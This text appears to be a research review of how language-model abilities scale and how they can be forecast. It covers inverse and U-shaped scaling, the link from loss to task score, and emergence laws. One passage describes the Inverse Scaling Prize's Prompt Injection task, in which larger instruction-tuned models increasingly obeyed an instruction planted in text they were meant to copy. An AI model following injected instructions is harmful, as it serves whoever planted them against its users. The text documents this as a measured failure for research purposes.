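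A third approach defines a capability by a use or a harm. To complete a tax return, a model must read forms, apply rules and calculate correctly, and even occasional errors may be unacceptable. For a harmful ability, occasional success may be enough to cause concern. A model with a 5 per cent success rate would then count as having the harmful ability but not as being able to complete tax returns. The capability may also be one that a person and a model have together, since a model that can't write malware alone might still help an inexperienced programmer write it.

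This approach fits practical decisions best because it specifies the outcome that matters and how reliably it has to happen. It also makes forecasting hardest. Such tasks often require several skills, so a model can't do them until it has acquired the last one, and the forecaster may not know which skill that will be. A reasonable compromise is to define the target by its use and predict it from broader scores. Ruan and colleagues did this with two collections of tasks in which models act as agents over many steps. They predicted GPT-4's overall results from those of weaker models, and programming scores had a large weight in both predictions. But they predicted an average over many tasks, which is weaker evidence of whether a model can finish any particular one.

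## Abilities that get worse before they get better

On some tasks, scores fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. If the scores later recover, the scaling is U-shaped. Most of the accounts so far assume instead that a larger model does at least as well as a smaller one, apart from chance differences between runs. Inverse and U-shaped scaling can both occur while pretraining loss improves steadily, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting ordinary text, and some tasks require an answer that ordinary text would rarely contain.

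### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks. Entrants submitted 99 datasets, and the organisers tested them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind trained with roughly 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The largest model was Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. Some of the models were private, so entrants couldn't tailor questions to a particular model's quirks. Contractors also checked samples of the answers and agreed with at least 98 per cent of them on every winning task. The check was needed because an easy true-or-false test with its labels swapped would also show inverse scaling.

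Eleven tasks won third prizes. None won a larger prize, partly because many entrants hadn't shown that failing their task would matter much in the real world. The organisers proposed four causes:

| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example | Typical error of larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the prompt | 4 | Memo Trap: finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy" | "Fonder" |
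| Imitation of human mistakes | 1 | Modus Tollens: if John has a pet, he has a dog, and he has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | "No" |
| An easier task that resembles the real one | 4 | NeQA: choose what a beagle is not, a dog or a pigeon | "Dog" |
| Misleading examples in the prompt | 2 | Hindsight Neglect: judge whether a bet was wise, after examples in which all the wise bets won and all the unwise ones lost | Judging the bet by its outcome |

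The evidence is weaker for some tasks, such as Modus Tollens. The right answer to every Modus Tollens question is "yes", so a model that merely comes to prefer the word "no" drops from 100 per cent to zero, and most models did score close to one extreme or the other. The evidence from Memo Trap is more convincing because scores fell similarly in most model families, despite their different training texts.

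### PaLM and later models

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the same tasks to Google's PaLM models. The largest, with 540 billion parameters, had used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Six of the eleven tasks became U-shaped, four still showed inverse scaling, and one improved throughout. The six U-shaped tasks had these accuracies, in per cent, with the original prompts:

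| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Sig Figs (rounding to significant figures) | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |
| Resisting Correction (copying text without fixing its errors) | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
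| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |

McKenzie and colleagues replied that the larger PaLM models still did worse than small ones on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA. The same is true of Modus Tollens, so the largest model beat the smallest on only two of the six tasks. The label "U-shaped" covers both a full recovery and a small rise from a low point. With four model sizes and one run at each, a small recovery is hard to distinguish from noise.

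Changing the prompt also changed the trends. When Wei, Kim and colleagues added one solved example, the trends on the four tasks that had still shown inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat. An example with its reasoning written out raised the largest model's NeQA score from 40 to 89 per cent, but lowered its Sig Figs score from 60 to 32.5 per cent. A falling curve therefore reflects the prompt as well as the model, just as scores reflected task demands in Hu and Frank's study.

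These results describe models from 2022 and earlier. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 did well on Modus Tollens, Repetitive Algebra and Into the Unknown, which asks which of two facts would help to answer a question. Larger PaLM models had scored worse on Into the Unknown, so a later model reversed at least one of the persistent declines. But GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap. McKenzie and colleagues had no compute figure for GPT-4, so we can't tell from its scores at what scale the improvements came.

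In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) ran prize tasks on models that write out their reasoning before answering. Accuracy showed little tendency to fall as the models reasoned for longer. This comparison varies reasoning length rather than model size, so it doesn't show whether the original declines persist among newer models of different sizes.

### A distractor and a true task

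Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that every prize task contains a true task and a distractor. In NeQA, the distractor is to answer the question as if the word "not" were missing. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, so they are consistently wrong. Large models can do the true task. The researchers call this explanation speculative and did not test it directly.

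It can be written as a formula for questions with two options. Let t be the probability that a model does the true task, and let d be the probability that it does the distractor when it has not done the true task. If it does neither, it guesses. Then

accuracy = t + (1 − t)(1 − d)/2

| Model | t | d | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| Large | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |

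The medium model is better than the small one at the true task, yet its score is 31 points lower. The score falls whenever the growth in d, multiplied by (1 − t), exceeds the growth in t, multiplied by (1 + d). Once d stops growing, any gain in t raises the score. The score gets back above chance only when t exceeds d/(1 + d), which is one half when the distractor is fully learned.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine t and d. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 29 per cent on NeQA, which fits both t = 0 with d = 0.42 and t = 0.29 with d = 1. In the first case the model can't handle negation at all and its score may fall further, while in the second the decline is over. A tester could estimate d by asking the same questions without "not", but Wei, Kim and colleagues warn that the two tasks may also support each other, so measuring them separately would be imperfect.

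The formula also assumes that a model able to do both tasks will do the true one. If it does the distractor task instead, accuracy is (1 − d)(1 + t)/2. A model with t = 0.9 then scores 0.95 before it learns the distractor task (d = 0) and 0.19 when d reaches 0.8. Under the first formula, it would still score 0.91 at that point. Under the second formula, scores can rise and then fall.

Performance on Prompt Injection, one of the eleven winners, has this inverted-U shape. In this task, a model must copy or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them, and the last sentence contains an instruction. The loss on the correct output fell until models reached about 10²¹ FLOP, as they learned to follow the copying pattern. Beyond that it rose, apparently because models began to follow the inserted instruction. The models with the highest losses came from two series that had been further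 trained to give helpful responses or follow instructions. McKenzie and colleagues expected this weakness to continue with scale unless training taught models to distinguish instructions from other input. Because the task is scored by loss, some of the rise could also reflect greater confidence in wrong outputs that smaller models already favoured.

### Declines during a training run

*Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) tested whether a model gets worse at some tasks as it trains, which comparing finished models of different sizes can't show. It evaluated eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between 4 billion and 300 billion training tokens. The tests were the ten multiple-choice tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize and two versions of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods.

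On eight of the twelve tasks, the 12-billion-parameter model got worse as training went on. On five of these (both versions of TruthfulQA, Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap and Pattern Match Suppression), larger models declined more steeply. On Resisting Correction, only the largest model declined, and it had earlier been among the best, so a test midway through training would have overestimated how reliable the finished model was at copying. There was only one run at each size, so the drop could be specific to that run. However, Michaelov and Bergen note that the 52-billion-parameter model in the Inverse Scaling Prize tests was also the only one of its series to decline on this task.

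TruthfulQA is also on Wei, Tay and colleagues' list of emergent abilities, so performance on the same test can count as falling or emergent, depending on the range of scales researchers examine and how they score it.

The Pattern Match Suppression task may help explain how a decline begins. A model has to break an alternating sequence such as A, B, A, B, while induction heads continue such sequences. McKenzie and colleagues saw accuracy drop at about a billion training tokens in all but the smallest Anthropic model they followed. If induction heads cause the drop, the formula that Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider fitted to the timing of those heads might forecast when the decline starts. But the heads formed somewhat later than that in the models Olsson and colleagues studied, so the connection needs testing. Even if it holds, the formula would not predict the recovery.

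In some runs, accuracy changed direction more than once. On the Resisting Correction task, the largest Anthropic model's accuracy fell, rose sharply and then fell again during training.

### Easy and hard questions

Opposite trends can also cancel out within a benchmark. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and divided its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. They used a version of the Brier score that depends only on the correct option's probability, normalized across the listed options. As compute increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. These trends roughly offset each other at first, which kept the overall score flat. The overall score started rising sharply at about the point where performance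 on the easy questions began its second rise. Five BIG-bench tasks showed similar patterns to varying degrees.

One hard question from an ordinary exam asks where heat doesn't flow without external energy. The smaller models gave the right option the lowest probability of the four and tended to favour the answer that would be right without "doesn't". Models make the same error on NeQA.

However, the way Wu and Lo grouped the questions may produce part of the pattern. They defined difficulty by the average performance of the models below the threshold, then plotted those same models' scores on each group. Suppose models first develop a shared habit of choosing option C as they grow. Questions with C as the right answer will look easy and improve, and the others will look hard and get worse, even though no model has learned anything about either group. Using separate models to set the difficulty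 levels would show how much of the divergence remains.

The pattern also depends on how performance is scored. When Wu and Lo used plain accuracy, the hardest groups fell below chance and stayed near zero instead of forming a clear U. When they left out the rescaling step, the declines disappeared on the arithmetic and Persian-language tasks. They also found no such pattern on three benchmarks whose scores rise steadily, including ARC and HellaSwag.

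A forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich uses this pattern. It fits one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, using only models below the threshold, then averages the two and converts the result to accuracy. On MMLU it predicted a rise that a standard S-shaped fit missed. But the researchers had identified the threshold by hand from the full accuracy curve, and they chose the types of curve knowing the shapes they wanted to fit. The hard-question curve is a parabola, so if it is fitted to a decline that is levelling off, it must eventually turn upwards. The easy-question curve was less stable. When the cutoff was lowered from 3 × 10²² to about 2 × 10²² FLOP, one version of it no longer captured the rise on MMLU.

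### Longer answers

A model's score can also fall when it uses more computation on each answer, with its parameters unchanged. Gema and colleagues asked models how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, and put irrelevant statistics or computer code before the question. The correct answer was always two. With irrelevant mathematics in the prompt, Claude Opus 4's accuracy was nearly perfect with little reasoning, but fell to about 85 to 90 per cent with more. With five distractions in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 per cent.

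The R1 result comes from comparing longer and shorter answers to the same question. Confusion may make answers longer, rather than the reverse, and R1's accuracy didn't fall when the researchers set the reasoning budget. Opus 4's accuracy fell under both procedures, which is better evidence that longer reasoning caused the drop. However, OpenAI's o3 improved with a larger budget when the distraction was code. Accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high throughout.

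Training can change how reasoning length affects accuracy. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an audio model's accuracy initially collapsed as its reasoning got longer. After training with a new method, the model benefited from reasoning, with the best results at about 35 to 40 tokens.

Long answers may also make large models look worse than small ones. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 problems (7.7 per cent), models of up to 10 billion parameters beat those of about 70 billion or more by an average of 28 points. Hakim then asked seven models to answer these problems briefly, with a limit of 50 words for mathematics. The large models' accuracy rose from 40 to 66.5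 per cent and the small models' fell by 3 points, cutting the gap from 44 points to 15.

On the selected mathematics and science problems, the large models moved ahead of the small ones, but these sets had only 13 and 11 problems. On reading comprehension, the gap grew slightly. Hakim calls the overall reduction an upper bound, because the large models in this experiment were partly chosen for their tendency to overelaborate. Two of the four also had fewer than 70 billion parameters, below the study's own cutoff. A problem counted as inverse whenever the small models' average was higher, so some of the 115 will be due to chance. Still, the experiment suggests that many of these failures come from how large models answer by default rather than from a lack of ability.

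### Which accounts allow a decline

A theory in which networks only add helpful skills can't explain a falling score, whatever order the skills are learned in. The formulas for combined skills and for the growth of a giant component can't explain one either, because the values they give only rise. To explain a fall, each needs some form of competition, in which learning one thing makes a network less likely to use another.

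The quantization model can easily be extended in this way. Each quantum lowers the loss on training text, but it may also lower the score on a particular test. Suppose that one quantum completes familiar sayings and another, much rarer, changes the ending on request. Networks would learn the second only at a larger scale, and Memo Trap scores would be low in between. This version predicts both the fall and the recovery, but a forecaster would also need to know which quanta help or harm the test score, and which one determines the answer when a network has both.

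The measurement account can describe a decline, because a model's score falls if the probability of a wrong option grows faster than that of the right one. The declines that disappeared without rescaling fit this description, but the account doesn't explain why the wrong option gains probability. Chance can lower the average score at some sizes, as in the counting experiment with many seeds, but it probably doesn't explain declines that recur across most model families.

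No one has used these accounts to predict a turning point in advance. McKenzie and colleagues say that nobody knows how to predict the scale at which a given task will recover. They think recovery is plausible for distractor tasks and misleading examples, but harder to foresee when the cause is memorised text or human error. Measuring the distractor separately would only partly help. If d is close to 1 and the model follows the true task once it has learned it, the score can't fall much further, but t could stay near zero indefinitely. On Pattern Match Suppression, PaLM scored 0 per cent at 8 billion parameters and 0.1 per cent at 540 billion, with 68 times the compute.

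## Extrapolating task scores from smaller models

Forecasting is easier when smaller models can already do part of a task, because the forecaster can extend the trend in their scores. Even then, researchers' forecasts for single tasks have often been far off, although they have predicted the average score over many tasks to within a percentage point.

### From compute to loss to score

The usual method has two steps. A scaling law converts the planned run's parameters and training tokens into a pretraining loss, and a second formula converts that loss into a task score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give the second formula as

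y = a·exp(c·x) + b

Here y is the task score, and a, b and c are constants that the forecaster fits to smaller models. Lourie, Hu and Cho describe x as perplexity, but in the work they take the formula from, x is the loss. That work is by Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, who predict the error rate:

error rate = ε − k·exp(−γ × loss)

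This is the same curve with b = ε, a = −k and c = −γ. If ε = k = 1 and γ is the length of the answer in tokens, it becomes the exact-match formula from the measurement account. Gadre and colleagues instead fit all three constants to the data.

Suppose that ε = 0.9, k = 3 and γ = 1. At losses of 3, 2.5 and 2 nats, the predicted error rate is 75, 65 and 49 per cent, so each half-nat reduction in loss lowers the error rate by more than the last. Errors in predicting the loss carry over into the predicted error rate. At a loss of 2 nats, misjudging the loss by 0.05 nats shifts the predicted error rate by 2 percentage points. The predicted error rate always falls as loss falls, so the curve can't describe a U-shaped trend.

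### An accurate average of inaccurate forecasts

Gadre and colleagues tested the method on 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three collections of web text and other sources (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb). Many of the models were trained on far more than the usual 20 tokens per parameter, since developers often train a small model for longer so that they can use a model that takes less compute to run. At any fixed number of tokens per parameter, the loss above the floor fell as a power of compute, and the exponent was about the same for each number.

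The first step worked well. From runs that used about 300 times less compute in total, the researchers predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7 per cent. For the second step they spent more, about a twentieth of the compute of their largest model. The table shows how far their forecasts for that model were from its actual error rate, as a percentage of that rate:

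| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average over 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 79.6 | 0.14 |
| RedPajama | 5.2 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 25.7 | 0.05 |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 82.0 | 2.94 |

If a model's actual error rate were 30 per cent, a forecast that missed by 80 per cent of that rate would be either 54 or 6 per cent. The average across tasks was much easier to predict, as expected if forecasting errors on separate tasks partly cancel out. But an accurate average does little to help a developer predict whether a model will acquire a particular ability.

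Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from a set of 46 because at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance on them, so they were forecasting abilities that small models had already begun to show. The forecasts also depended heavily on one fairly large model, with 1.4 billion parameters, which took nearly nine tenths of the compute for the second step. Without it, the error in the forecast of the RedPajama average rose from 0.05 to 10.6 per cent.

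### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

The best-known forecast for a frontier model is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's results on a subset of HumanEval, a set of programming problems whose solutions must pass automatic tests. OpenAI fitted a power law to results from smaller models and extrapolated it from about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, as Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. OpenAI predicted the mean logarithm of the pass rate from compute, without using the loss.

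Zero has no finite logarithm, so this measure works only for problems that the smaller models solve at least occasionally. It also differs from the usual score, the average pass rate. If a model solves one problem 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time, the average is 50 per cent, but the mean logarithm corresponds to 30 per cent. OpenAI noted that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale even when the overall trend was smooth.

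Scores on Hindsight Neglect, an Inverse Scaling Prize task about judging bets, had fallen as models got larger. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 reversed this decline, as the largest PaLM model had. Extrapolating from the earlier scores would have predicted a poor result for both models.

Meta used two steps to forecast how Llama 3 (2024) would score on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. It predicted the model's loss on the correct answers from training compute, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy. This loss is more relevant to the score than loss on general text, but accuracy also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. The S-shaped curve therefore holds only if those probabilities keep changing in the same way as models grow.

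### Predicting the score directly from compute

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, argue that the intermediate step does more harm than good. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, mostly on web text with some code and mathematics, and fitted a formula with only two constants for each task:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Suppose that −ln Q is proportional to C^(−α), where C is training compute and Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. If α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q. A small model for which −ln Q is 4 has a Q of 2 per cent, and four successive tenfold increases in compute raise Q to 14, 37, 61 and 78 per cent. A power law for −ln Q therefore gives an S-shaped curve for the score.

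Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP with 20 tokens per parameter, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. In their comparison of methods, the direct formula missed by 1.5 percentage points on average, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. The two-step curves often fit the smaller models better but extrapolated worse, which the researchers attribute to errors in the loss forecast growing in the second step. The direct formula's largest miss on any of the twelve benchmarks was 5.6 points, on the math word problems in GSM8K.

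An extension covers different numbers of tokens per parameter, and another predicts the chance of solving a HumanEval problem within several attempts.

These are good results for single tasks, but the extrapolation was short. Gadre and colleagues tried to predict scores at about 20 times more compute, and OpenAI at about a thousand times more. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded from the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores were too noisy. They found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed between tasks.

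Other direct methods add an input or predict a different quantity. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts the score from both training compute and the amount of relevant text in the prompt, and lowers the prediction when the prompt exceeds the model's context limit. Accounting for the prompt matters on tasks where a model does much better with more worked examples or documents. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best performance attainable with a given amount of compute rather than the average. A developer planning safeguards may care more about that upper limit, because further training after pretraining can raise a model's score well above the average for its compute.

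### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Lourie, Hu and Cho went back to all 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data and sorted them by how the score changed as pretraining loss fell. On 18 of them, or 39 per cent, performance followed the exponential formula closely. They sorted the other 28 into five types:

- inverse: performance gets worse as the loss falls;
- nonmonotonic: it changes direction at least once;
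- noisy: it improves, but with too much scatter for a reliable forecast;
- trendless: it has no visible relation to the loss;
- breakthrough: it stays flat and then rises steeply, so the early part of the curve reveals little about the rest.

Inverse scaling and sudden jumps appeared here in an ordinary collection of benchmarks that someone else had assembled for another purpose. They can look more like curiosities when researchers search for them, as in the Inverse Scaling Prize.

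The share of tasks that are predictable depends on the range of training compute tested. Gadre and colleagues' largest models used about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, a quarter of the compute at which GPT-3 models began to add three-digit numbers. Some tasks that looked trendless or noisy over this range might show a clear trend in larger models, and some that looked predictable might stop improving or get worse.

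Lourie, Hu and Cho found an example of this when they compared ten of the tasks with results from another project, DataDecide. In DataDecide's results, scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, had no trend because the models' losses were too similar. Gadre and colleagues' models covered a wider range of losses, and a trend was visible. On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, scores followed a clean curve in DataDecide's results but changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' data. The two projects gave models different numbers of answer choices on that test. They also differed in model design and in how they presented the tasks, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

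The text used to measure the loss can also change the conclusion. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured the loss on C4 text, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured it on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed better, even though the task scores were the same. One likely reason is that C4 models are weaker at code than their general ability would suggest, so a C4 model with the same loss on code as a RedPajama model tends to be better at other things. This is a serious problem for choosing between training sets, but less so for a developer extrapolating from smaller models trained on a single set.

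Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to current practice. They point out that neural networks were once notoriously hard to train, and that training them became routine as researchers learned how to design and adjust them. Forecasting methods could improve in the same way.

### Holding the training data fixed

The importance of the training data is also the main finding of Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) in *LLMs on the Line*. They examined more than 6,000 checkpoints and compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions. The two were related by

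answer loss = K × (text loss − text floor)^κ + answer floor

where K and κ are fitted constants and the floors are the lowest losses that models trained on that data could reach. Changing the training data shifted this curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or the network's architecture usually moved it only a little, and model size, context length and training settings hardly affected it.

A comparison of three small models, each trained on about 8 billion tokens, shows the difference. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and Mamba is an architecture quite unlike the transformer that Llama uses. The losses are in nats:

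| Model | Training data | Average loss on general text | Average loss on correct answers | Loss on correct MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |

The two Mamba models were almost equally good at predicting general text, but the one trained on educational pages was much better at predicting exam answers. The two C4 models had similar losses throughout, despite their different architectures.

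Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the correct answer rather than accuracy, so the summary researchers sometimes give, "equal loss means equal ability", overstates their result. One of their Mamba models followed the curve on ARC Challenge without ever scoring above chance. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They checked it by plotting accuracy against pretraining loss for two transformer designs on a few easy tasks, and both designs followed the same curve, as Du and colleagues' models of different sizes had.

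If the claim is right, a developer can apply a known relation between loss and score to a new architecture. To predict the score at a loss lower than any model has yet reached, the developer still has to extrapolate that relation, which may be one of the irregular ones.

### How small the smaller models can be

*Small-Scale Experiments* also addresses how much compute the first step needs. Many researchers consider scaling laws unreliable when they are fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues attribute much of the unreliability to poorly tuned hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. They fitted laws for pretraining loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million.

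No law was visible with 4 settings tried at each size, and the results with 16 were still too noisy for a reliable fit. A law was clear with 64 settings but extrapolated poorly, becoming accurate only with 256. Smaller models need a wider search because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28 per cent chance of finding such a setting for the smaller model and a 73 per cent chance for the larger.

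The search is practical because the runs are tiny. If training text grows in proportion to parameters, training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training about 65,000 models with 4 million.

Even careful tuning doesn't make distant forecasts reliable. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out because their estimates of the floor varied widely. This affected a decision about where in a transformer to put normalization, the operation that keeps the network's internal values in a steady range. In the extrapolated curves, putting it after each block eventually did better if each design had its own floor, but putting it before each block stayed better if the two shared one. The researchers chose to put it before each block because that did better within the range they had tested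 and was easier to tune.

These results all concern pretraining loss. Forecasting a task score from such small models would add the uncertainty of predicting the score from the loss, and models this small perform no better than chance on many tasks.

### Forecasts from the start of a run

Once a large run has started, a developer can also use its early part to forecast the rest. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to do this instead of choosing a formula. Its inputs are the accuracies a model has reached so far, the amount of compute between measurements, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of held-out text. From these it predicts a range of likely accuracies at a later point. It learned from 144 public training runs, each tested on 66 tasks.

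Given the first 20 per cent of each new run, the network predicted later accuracy with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. A logistic curve, the standard S-shaped formula, had an error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true later loss. The network also outperformed the curve on models of up to 12 billion parameters after training only on models of at most a billion. Its ranges meant to contain 80 per cent of outcomes contained 77.6 per cent.

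About nine tenths of the improvement over the logistic curve remained when the network was given only the earlier accuracies and no token probabilities. Much of its advantage may therefore come from information about how the particular run had begun, which the logistic curve did not use. Small errors are also weaker evidence of forecasting skill when scores vary little. On MMLU, the network's average error was 2.0 points, but guessing the average score from the training runs gave an error of only 3.9, since most of the models scored within a narrow range. HellaSwag scores varied more, and the network's error of 0.5 points, compared with 6.6 for guessing the average, is much better evidence of skill.

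In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for a measure that would improve smoothly before the task score did. They gave a model an expert's solution and measured how well it predicted each next token, for example by how often the expert's token was among its top five predictions. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still be able to predict tokens in a good solution, so this measure can change while accuracy stays at chance.

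Patel and colleagues used the first 80,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter model's training to forecast its accuracy on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. Their expert-solution forecast was off by 2.4 points on average, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. But the best method varied between tasks. On ARC-Easy, the expert-solution forecast missed by 4.9 points and the loss forecast by 0.1. On OpenBookQA, the expert-solution forecast missed by 6.9 points, while the compute forecast was almost exact. These results all come from one training run, and Patel and colleagues have not shown that the method can forecast accuracy on hard reasoning tests.

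### What a forecast needs

The forecaster has to choose the task and scoring method in advance, because an accurate average can hide large errors on the task that matters, and changing the number of answer choices may change the trend. The training data also has to stay much the same. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, scores on general questions still followed their formula, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. Developers usually try to improve the data between the small runs and the large one, so a curve fitted to the small runs may no longer apply.

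Finally, the method needs a visible trend in the smaller models' scores, and sometimes there is almost none, as with GPT-3's three-digit addition. Krajewski and colleagues ignore scores less than 5 points above chance. Their rule leaves only one of the smaller models, the 13-billion-parameter one, which scored 8 per cent, and one score can't determine the formula's two constants. The largest model used about 13.5 times as much compute. An α of 0.3 and an α of 0.93 both fit the 8 per cent score, but the first predicts that the largest model will score 31 per cent and the second predicts 80 per cent, which is what it actually scored.

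## Forecasting an ability that no smaller model shows

When every available model scores at chance, a forecaster has no trend to extend. Researchers have still made some successful forecasts by training weak models further on the task, sampling enough answers to catch very rare successes, and looking for part of the mechanism that the ability needs. All three methods require the forecaster to know which ability to look for.

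### Bringing the threshold within reach

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict when larger models would succeed at a task, using only models that scored at or near chance on it. Finetuning means training a finished model further, here on examples of a single task. A finetuned model can often do a task that it fails when it sees only a few worked examples in its prompt. Snell and colleagues describe performance on a task as

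score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

where B is the score at chance, A is how fast the score rises, and E is the point of emergence, the pretraining loss at which the rise begins. Stronger models have lower losses, so a higher E means that weaker models can do the task. The method has four steps:

1. Take checkpoints from a model's pretraining run that score at chance when prompted.
2. Finetune each checkpoint on samples of different sizes from the task's training examples, and test the results. With more examples, E rises.
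3. Fit an "emergence law" to this shift, E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C, where D is the number of finetuning examples and k, α and C are constants.
4. Extend the curve to the few-shot case, in which the model is only prompted. Zero has no logarithm, so Snell and colleagues set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

Suppose the point of emergence is 2.24 nats after finetuning on 6,400 examples and 2.10 after finetuning on 400. For a prompt with five examples, the law fitted to these two points predicts 1.88 nats if α is 1 and 1.99 if α is 2. The two curves diverge below 400 examples, so the smallest finetuning samples are the most informative. In the experiments, these samples often had a few hundred examples, while the prompts for the four main tasks had five to seven.

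Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model from OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA models. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions to find where the abilities actually appeared. The first three columns of numbers are in nats, and the last shows how much more compute the first successful model used than the strongest model needed for an acceptable forecast:

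| Task | Actual point of emergence | Forecast | Error | Lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.814 | 1.855 | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 1.984 | 2.006 | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.827 | 1.830 | 0.003 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 1.833 | 1.769 | 0.064 | 2.3 times |

A forecast counted as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the loss at which the ability appeared. That margin is generous, since it equals the difference in loss between the 13-billion and 34-billion-parameter models in Meta's LLaMA 2 family. On CoLA, the ability appeared at a higher loss than forecast, and therefore in a weaker model. For a harmful ability, this error would be more dangerous than forecasting it too early.

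The errors in the table come from fits that used all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints. To measure how far ahead the method can predict, Snell and colleagues removed the later checkpoints. The MMLU error was 0.076 nats with two removed and 0.66 with three. On CommonsenseQA, removing only the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.99. Using one random sample of each size instead of two raised it from 0.003 to either 0.035 or 1.56, depending on which sample they kept. In the case with the 1.56 error, at least 95 per cent of the method's probability distribution was more than 1.6 nats from the truth, so a forecaster could not have detected the error from the stated uncertainty.

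Forecasting about four times ahead in compute would not have been enough to predict the largest GPT-3 model from the second largest. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast covered a thousandfold increase in compute, but it was for problems that smaller models could sometimes solve.

Snell and colleagues also tried a harder test, the programming problems in APPS. The LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16 per cent of them when prompted. The emergence law put the threshold at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, or 225 to 830 billion when the uncertainty was estimated another way. Snell and colleagues could not check the forecast because they had no larger model trained on the same data.

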